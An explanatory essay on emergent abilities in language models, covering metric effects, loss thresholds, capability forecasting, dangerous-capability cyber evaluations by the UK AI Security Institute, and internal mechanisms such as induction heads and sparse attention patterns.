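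The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If 90 per cent of tasks used them, about 90 per cent of emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. The paper does not give that share, but it reports that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, so emergence could sometimes have appeared under the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They took the tasks where its multiple-choice grade had jumped and scored them again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

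They also warn that there are many places to look for a jump. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure of about a million is too high), and a few of them would probably show a jump by chance.

Wei's better reply is that some jumps survive a change of measure. On a task that involves transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself breaks sharply from its earlier trend. Wei also gives an example in which several BIG-bench metrics that award partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size.

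Metrics that give partial credit can still produce abrupt curves. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE-L-Sum, which scores a text by the word sequences it shares with reference texts, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5 to 10 per cent. The kink in the loss is therefore the stronger of Wei's two examples.

Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Steady improvement in p cannot produce such a curve, because pᴸ rises whenever p rises. The reversal must therefore reflect a real change in the models' answers rather than an effect of exact-match scoring, though the change could still be gradual under a finer metric.

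### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues produced sudden jumps in small vision models to show that a metric alone can create them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it, on a standard collection of small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then scored each network by the share of images it rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. With suitable cut-offs, this score stayed flat as the networks grew and then rose abruptly.

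They tested networks that classify handwritten digits and characters, giving a point only when a network classified every image in a group correctly, and got similar curves. A network that classifies half of all images correctly gets five in a row right only 3 per cent of the time, while one that classifies 90 per cent correctly gets five in a row right 59 per cent of the time.

Stanford HAI, an institute for human-centred AI, notes that vision researchers do not normally use such harsh metrics, which may explain why nobody had reported emergent abilities in large vision models. The experiment shows that the metric alone can cause a jump. To find out whether it did so in a particular language model, researchers would need to score that model's outputs again with a different metric.

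### A threshold that continuous metrics did not remove

Du and colleagues did this with models they had trained themselves. They put training loss on the horizontal axis instead of the number of parameters, which they suspected was the wrong measure because a small model with plenty of good training data can beat a large one. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation.

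The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and later gave the copies 12 tests. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whichever model they came from.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese.

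Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from the metric. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The curve still turned at about the same loss.

The Brier score started to improve earlier. But a model that gives 25 per cent to each of four options gets a Brier score of 0.75, and above the threshold the models did no better than that. A model that confidently chooses wrong answers can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any right answers. This could explain part of LaMDA's smooth improvement.

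The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to explain the threshold either. RACE, a reading test with the same format and similar prompts, was among the eight tests on which scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU and C-Eval have a threshold because their questions are harder and need broader knowledge.

These results count against the idea that a continuous metric will always reveal steady progress. But they do not show a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The team tried continuous metrics on only two of the four tests. GSM8K requires a written answer and is scored by exact match, so its flat stretch could still be an effect of pᴸ.

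Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition works well for small models that have had a lot of training, but the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their setup, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

### A test that one model always failed and two always passed

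Pass-or-fail scores are still common in tests of current models, particularly for long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and measures whether AI models can break into them unaided. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberate weakness.

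OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against misuse switched off. It does not call the result emergence, but a jump from 0 to 100 per cent is the kind of pattern people usually mean by the word.

Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt, so the formula for tokens applies roughly to steps too. In a hypothetical attack with 32 steps, a model that gets past each step 93 per cent of the time will complete about 10 per cent of runs and has a 29 per cent chance of failing 12 runs in a row. A model that gets past each step 99.9 per cent of the time will complete 97 per cent of runs and will probably complete all 12.

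So a modest improvement on every step could turn consistent failure into consistent success. But GPT-5.6 Sol might equally have been excellent at every step except one, which it could not do at all, and its successors might then have acquired the missing skill. Either explanation would produce the same scores. The formula also simplifies real attacks, in which a model can retry a step or look for another route. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

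A pass-or-fail score also can't show improvement once models reach the maximum. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100 per cent, though the median time to break in fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

AISI has published more informative data for an earlier range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, never did, so the completion rates were 30 per cent and zero. But Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which looks much more like ordinary progress.

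Even the average number of steps completed can mislead if one step is far harder than the rest, because models will get stuck there. It would be most useful to know the success rate at each step among the runs that reached it, for several models with the same token budget. If every rate rose a little from one model to the next, the jump in the final score would come from multiplying the step rates together. If one rate went from zero to nearly 100 per cent while the others barely moved, the jump would reflect a particular new skill that needed explaining.

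Zero Energy is harder to analyse this way because it has no planned route, so runs may take different paths. Testers could still record common milestones, such as the first working password or control of a second machine. They could also start some runs partway through. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to use two starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one where the attacker already has a foothold.

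GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests, but the results suggest that Sol already had some hacking ability. The security company Irregular ran both models on several sets of hacking problems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easy problems in one set rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, and on the hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. On a test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

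### What a score can reveal about the model

Schaeffer and colleagues established that the sharpness of a curve depends on the metric. The same GPT-3 outputs produced a steep curve under one metric and a gradual one under another, so a steep curve alone is not evidence of an abrupt change in the model. They are less consistent about how much metric choice explains. They call it "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but later stress that language models may still have some. The later statement fits the evidence better, because Wei found a kink in the loss, and Du and colleagues found a threshold under continuous metrics.

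A smooth curve can also mislead, because it can hide sudden jumps. If a test covers a thousand separate facts or skills, and each is acquired suddenly but at a different model size, the average score will rise gradually, and so will the average probability of the right answer. Changing the metric cannot reveal the separate jumps, but scoring each skill on its own might.

Scores also measure only a model's outputs. Two networks could give identical answers to addition problems, one by recalling similar sums from its training text and the other by carrying digits from column to column. If a network switched from the first method to the second during training, its score might jump, rise slowly or stay the same. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to learn whether it switched.

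## Can the arrival of a new ability be predicted?

Researchers can predict some new abilities, though usually only a short way ahead. How abruptly an ability appears doesn't determine whether it can be predicted. Water freezes abruptly, but a thermometer and a weather forecast are enough to predict roughly when a puddle will freeze. A test score can also drift up and down gradually as models grow, with no trend to extrapolate.

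A claim that an ability is "unpredictable" is incomplete unless it specifies the data, the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looks. For example, two small models might have losses of 1.02 and 0.51 per token on a task with ten-token answers. Both would probably score zero on 50 exact-match questions, and a forecaster could not tell from those scores alone whether larger models would ever succeed. If the forecaster also knew the losses and assumed they would keep halving from one model to the next, he or she would expect the next three models to score about 8, 28 and 53 per cent.

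Both forecasters see an equally steep rise, but only the first would call the ability emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind before GPT-4 had finished training. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions, one of which was the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code. To predict this loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very close.

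The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of the training computation, and fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 counts as much as a rise from one in ten to certainty, so progress is visible long before a model is useful. The drawback is that low pass rates take many attempts to measure. A model with a pass rate of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

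For this reason OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one the report plots, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Rogers and Luccioni's objection that OpenAI chose its target in advance is only partly fair. Naming the target beforehand makes a forecast more credible, because nobody can pick out the successes afterwards. But the choice limits how far the result generalises, because the smaller models in the fit had already solved every problem at least once. The forecast was therefore about how quickly a rare success becomes common, not about when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed. The problems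 closest to that description were the 15 that OpenAI excluded.

OpenAI also gives an example where extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Fine-tuning small models to find what is coming

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task lowered how capable a model had to be to start succeeding, compared with few-shot prompting, and that fine-tuning on more examples lowered it further.

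They turned this into a forecast using saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. They fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of data and plotted their scores against training loss. As the loss fell, each curve stayed flat at first and then bent upwards at some loss E. The bend moved with the number of examples, D, according to the formula E = k(log D)ᵃ + C, where k, a and C are constants fitted to the data. They then reduced D in the formula to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, to predict the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against the actual bend in OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had kept out of the fit.

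The prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. The team then repeated the prediction without the most advanced copies to find out how far ahead the method worked. The method could still predict when models would start to succeed on MMLU, using only models with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to succeed. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life).

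A small error in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that success would begin when the loss was 0.15 lower, and calculated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the predicted model size by a factor of nearly three. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 of that size.

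Small models' few-shot scores did not predict these abilities, but their scores after fine-tuning did. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way or only brings out an ability the model already had. If it brings out an existing ability, the smaller models did not lack that ability, so it never met the scaling definition of emergence.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

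Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 paper on metrics, worked with Schoelkopf and other colleagues to find where predictability disappears. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024).

In one study, researchers measured how closely models' scores on each question tracked their training computation. The first score was the log of the probability a model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score's correlation with computation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. The researchers then rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, as multiple-choice scoring does. The share of questions with correlations that high fell to about 40 per cent, and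 it fell again when they converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong scores.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It is correct if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the whole remaining 0.6. Larger models tend to give more probability to the right answer and also to the wrong options, probably because they have learned what a plausible answer looks like. The amount given to the wrong options varies greatly, so a forecaster has to predict it separately for every question.

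Using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation. This qualifies the 2023 argument that smoother metrics can make progress predictable. The Brier score can remove a jump from a curve without making the next point easier to forecast.

Tests with written answers avoid the problem of wrong options. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used smaller Pythia models to predict how often the largest, with 12 billion parameters, would solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They already knew the largest model's score and could check the predictions against it. The predictions were reliable only if the smaller models included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's computation.

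A curve that fits one family of models well may not hold for others. The curve fitted to Pythia's results on GSM8K levels off at a pass rate of around 14 per cent for single attempts, however much computation one adds. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on the same benchmark, although OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training problems in the model's training data. The curve describes only Pythia and its training text, so it would have been a poor guide to what other developers could achieve.

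### How often scores follow a trend

These studies each examined a few benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance had a simple relationship with training loss on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five groups. In the first four, performance got worse as the loss fell, got better and then worse, was very noisy, or had no trend. The fifth, "breakthrough", contained the sudden improvements usually called emergent. Forecasts can therefore fail for reasons other than emergence.

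The 39 per cent figure is for one simple family of curves, and a more flexible formula might fit more of the tasks. The results also changed with the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, which had used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the study with no visible trend had covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

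Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of larger ones. Their success depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a careless experiment can make progress look erratic. However, this result is about loss and does not overturn the earlier finding about tasks.

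### The order in which abilities arrive

It may be easier to predict which ability will come next than when it will come. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and tested saved copies on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

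The team recorded when each model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on each task, then compared the order in which models reached that level across 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Copying text came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation. This held even for models from different developers with different training data.

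The agreement depends on how one defines arrival. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can pass that mark without being able to do the task. They also put all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its list. Some of the agreement may therefore come from tasks that were too hard for any of these models, and those tasks give little information about timing.

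In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task arrived no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it arrived before one of them, and in 3 before both. Those 3 cases all involved picking out the first letter of a text, which suggests that this "simple" task was harder for the models than the researchers had assumed.

Liu and colleagues then predicted the training curves of combined tasks without using the scores on those tasks. They described each task by the average activity inside the model when it answered correctly. They estimated a task's score at each point in training by combining the scores on other tasks at that point, giving more weight to tasks with similar internal activity. The average R², here the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This measures whether the curves have the same shape, so a prediction that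 was 20 points too low throughout could still have an R² of 1. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, and it rose by an average of 13.5 points when the team used only simple tasks to make the predictions.

This is impressive evidence that related abilities develop together, but it isn't a forecast, because the method needs the other tasks' scores from the same moment in training and a model that already answers some of the held-out questions correctly. The stable order in which abilities appear is more useful in practice. A developer whose new model has just learned to change word forms could reasonably expect it to learn translation soon, though the order alone would not give a date.

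### Steady averages and sudden turning points

Combining many tests into one score usually makes progress look more regular. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a large number of benchmarks on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. A forecast based on them would have been too low by a larger margin each year, because scores on the index depend on new methods as well as on scale.

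People who use the models describe much less steady progress. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) lists three turning points. He dates the first to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 began to get most everyday coding problems right. The second came in mid-2026, with models that could pursue a goal by trying one approach after another. The third came that autumn, when models became good at 3D graphics and at designing games that were fun to play.

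Both accounts can be true. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, checking a model's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt means doing the job by hand. Using the model saves time only if it succeeds more than half the time. An improvement from 45 to 55 per cent would barely raise an index, but it would change how a person works. Willison's account of Opus 4.5 fits this pattern, since earlier models needed so much correction that they did not clearly save time.

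Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. A straight trend line from OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 137 in September 2024, would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead. A model can be ahead of a trend without having a new kind of ability. Willison was undecided whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth turning point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found it no better than a cheaper model for most purposes, but clearly worth using for difficult, complex or very long tasks.

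A model's score on the index also doesn't show which particular jobs it can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Surprise is weak evidence of emergence

Steady trends can surprise people, so experts' surprise at an ability doesn't show that it is emergent. Someone who is reluctant to expect fast growth can underestimate a trend year after year, even if it follows a straight line.

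Forecasters can also improve quickly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes competitions that Steinhardt ran to forecast benchmark scores. The forecasts made in 2021 were far too low for 2022, but those made in 2022 were much more accurate for 2023. If surprise were the test of emergence, language models would have shown much less of it in 2023 only because the forecasters had adjusted.

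### How much warning would policymakers get?

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues explained why unpredictable abilities matter for safety. Loss falls predictably as models grow, which gives companies a reason to build larger ones. But nobody can tell from the loss which abilities those models will have, so developers and governments may not foresee the risks.

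The dispute over metrics does not solve the problem of predicting new abilities. CSET reports that the US House Science Committee described the 2022 work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But Schaeffer and colleagues found their smoother metrics only after the jumps were known, and to give a warning, someone would have to find the right metric beforehand.

Later studies show how much warning is possible. Globaia estimates that the computation used for AI grows about fivefold a year, which gives a rough way to convert their results into time:

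| Target | Source | What the smaller models could do | Farthest successful forecast (computation) | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on most HumanEval problems | OpenAI | Solve each problem at least once in many attempts | 1,000 times | 4 years |
| Pass rate on GSM8K | Schaeffer and colleagues | Solve some problems occasionally | 100 times | 3 years |
| First success on MMLU | Snell and colleagues | Guess, unless fine-tuned | 4.3 times | 11 months |
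| First success on CommonsenseQA | Snell and colleagues | Guess, unless fine-tuned | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Policymakers most need warning before any model has shown an ability, but that is when the warning is shortest. Actual warning times could also be shorter than these, because developers do not always scale up gradually. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much computation as the next largest, so a method that can predict abilities only up to 4 times the current computation could have missed one that appeared between them. To get a warning from Snell's method, a developer would need to fine-tune and test copies of the model repeatedly during training, perhaps every time the computation doubled.

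Ganguli and colleagues' argument is therefore too pessimistic about abilities that researchers have already identified and can test easily, especially if small models sometimes succeed. It still holds for abilities that nobody has thought to test and for those that are difficult to measure. CSET's example is help with biological weapons. The RAND Corporation had groups of people spend hundreds of hours planning attacks, some with a language model and some without, and found no sign that the model helped. Such an experiment doesn't obviously yield a smooth curve that researchers could extrapolate to future models. Designing and running the trials also took until almost a year after GPT-4's release, when the model was already in wide use.

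## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

Gokhale (2023) argues in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* that researchers have to look inside a network to tell whether it has gained a new capability, because test scores cannot settle the question. Researchers can do this for a few simple abilities, and in some cases they have found a definite change inside the network at the moment the ability appeared.

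### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers, each with several attention heads. At every position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to each token up to that point and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They found that a particular pair of attention heads formed abruptly in models of every size that had more than one layer.

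Together, the two heads continue a repeated sequence. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", that each word is one token, and that the latest word is "Mrs" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has added to each token a record of the one before it, so "Dursley" is marked as having followed "Mrs". In a later layer, a copying head, called the induction head, attends mostly to tokens that followed "Mrs" and makes them more probable as the next word. The mechanism does not depend on particular words, and it can continue a repeated string of random tokens.

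Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, so the right token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change made a visible bump in the overall training loss, whereas the effect of learning a skill such as arithmetic would be too small to see. It also caused new mistakes. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now expected another "Dursley".

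Two interventions gave better evidence than this coincidence in timing. The team changed the design of some models so that a single head could match a token by the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which normally never learn much from context, then began to, and deeper models began earlier than usual. The team also switched off individual heads in small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

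For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, some of it based on only 15 saved copies of a model. They accepted that another change at the same moment, such as learning to combine layers, might have made several mechanisms possible at once. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test on an artificial sequence task, in which models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task.

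Induction heads fit the scaling sense of emergence poorly. They formed in models of every size tested except those with one layer, and models of very different sizes ended up with about the same difference in loss between the two positions. Larger models are still better at few-shot tasks, which this measure does not test directly.

### Abrupt learning and grokking

The formation of induction heads is an example of abrupt learning, in which the training loss drops suddenly. Abrupt learning is easy to confuse with grokking, in which a network improves on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

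A standard example of grokking is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A small network first memorises the sums in its training set and fails on all others. If training on the same sums continues for long enough, the network finds a general method and begins to solve the others too. Its accuracy on the training sums was already 100 per cent, so it doesn't reflect the change. Gokhale notes that below a critical number of training examples, the network never generalises, however long it trains.

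Explanations of grokking usually start from a network that has memorised its training set, so they may not apply to language models. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, point out that researchers generally study emergence in training runs where a network rarely sees the same example twice. Such a network does not go through a stage where it has memorised its training set.

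### The same size, different results

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the team tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters: models that could extend the method to longer numbers and models that mostly could not. As the models got wider or deeper, more of them were in the successful cluster.

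An average hides these clusters. Imagine ten runs at each of four sizes, in which a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed run scores zero:

| Model size | Successful runs out of ten | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 54 | 90 |
| Largest | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The average rises steadily, although no run scored close to 27 or 54. The median jumps from 0 to 90 when the number of successful runs rises only from three to six. A researcher who did only one run per size would see a single clean jump about 71 per cent of the time, but it could come at any of the three steps. About a quarter of the time, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

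Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides of the earlier dispute. They think the jumps are real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it. The clusters remained even when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, a measure with no cut-off. But the size at which a given run jumps depends partly on chance. Almost no run succeeded below a threshold of three layers or two attention heads per layer, and the typical run succeeded only at larger sizes.

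Chance can also make an ability seem to get worse with scale. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs improved throughout, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team started with Qwen2.5, an existing language model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, repeating the process 80 times. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run scored around 25 per cent or above. The overall training losses formed one smooth cluster, but the MMLU results did not.

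This evidence is weaker than the addition results. The 80 runs all began with mostly the same parameters, so they were not independent. Guessing on a four-option test would earn 25 per cent, so a score near zero also means that a model failed to give valid answers. Much of the difference between the clusters therefore came from whether the models used the right answer format.

Another experiment shows that an average score can hide which method a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using only examples where moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one gave the same result. They then tested sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English. Three-layer models scored about 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent,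 and most scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

### Attention patterns that arrive late

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind these chance successes. They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 saved copies from each run.

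Every task was a single prompt with one right next token. One prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8. The team said that the ability had emerged once the model gave "9" a higher probability than any other token. If the final saved copy of the model succeeded, they searched for that point by testing a copy from the middle of training, then one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of all 154. It works only if a model keeps the ability once it has it, which the team checked.

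All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to repeat the sequence, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size trained with different random seeds learned it at very different times.

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first copy that succeeded with the one saved just before it. They ran the prompt through the earlier copy with some of its heads using the later copy's attention patterns and everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the difference in the right token's probability. The earlier copy could evidently already do the rest of the computation, but its heads did not yet attend to the right tokens. Two of the important heads had changed from nearly even attention weights to the previous-token and copying patterns that make up an induction circuit.

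The method also worked for completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying whether John or Mary receives something in a sentence. The method gives better evidence than timing alone because the researchers changed the attention patterns and the ability followed.

However, the swap brings an ability forward by only one saved copy. For most of training, the copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The plots also show the probability of the right token, and plotting probability can make steady progress look sudden. If the probability rose tenfold with each copy, from 0.0009 to 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, the curve would seem flat until the last increase.

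Using single prompts also makes the jumps look sharper, because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. The important heads also differed between prompts. For the copying task in the largest model, only about 23 per cent of the heads in the top 16 for either of two prompts were in the top 16 for both, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The tasks were elementary and every model had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether complex abilities in larger models appear in the same way.

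### One row at a time

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task for which it is known. The model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three fixed input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The correct input bits can be written as a table with a row for each output bit.

The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in steps separated by long flat stretches. Each step coincided with the model learning one new row. In the step the researchers examined most closely, two attention heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to concentrating them on the bits in that row. Runs with other random seeds learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

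The task suggests why learning came in steps. A network that reads two of the three bits correctly still does no better than guessing, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. The number of possible patterns also matters, with 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose 8. With eight bits per row, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. It learned this harder version in under 1,000 steps when the researchers added a bias towards the right bits, which shows that the difficulty was in finding the bits rather than in the calculation.

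Longer inputs made the search harder. With 32 input bits, the model almost always failed unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts delay induction heads. Adding attention heads helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so adding more raises the chance that one finds the pattern. This might explain why larger language models acquire some abilities sooner. But the rows in this task depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a token by its content, and one may be harder to learn than the other.

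### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over many separate jumps. On their account, predicting text takes a vast number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, but most quanta matter for so little text that learning one barely changes the average loss.

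They show mathematically how this could produce a scaling law. They assume that a network learns skills in order from most to least used, that each prediction needs only one skill, and that learning a skill always reduces the loss on the predictions that need it by the same amount. They also assume that the share of predictions needing the kth most used skill is proportional to 1/kᵅ⁺¹, where α is a positive constant.

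Once the network has learned n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total share of all the skills after the nth. For large n, that sum is approximately the area under the curve 1/kᵅ⁺¹ from n to infinity, which is 1/(αnᵅ). The avoidable loss therefore falls in proportion to n⁻ᵅ. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters in the network, and the avoidable loss follows a power law in that number.

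With α = 1, for example, 61 per cent of predictions need the most common skill, 0.6 per cent need the tenth, and 0.006 per cent need the hundredth. A network that has learned the ten most common skills still lacks the one it needs for 5.8 per cent of predictions, and one that has learned a hundred lacks it for 0.6 per cent. Learning the hundredth skill completely changes the few predictions that need it, but the change would be invisible on a plot of the average.

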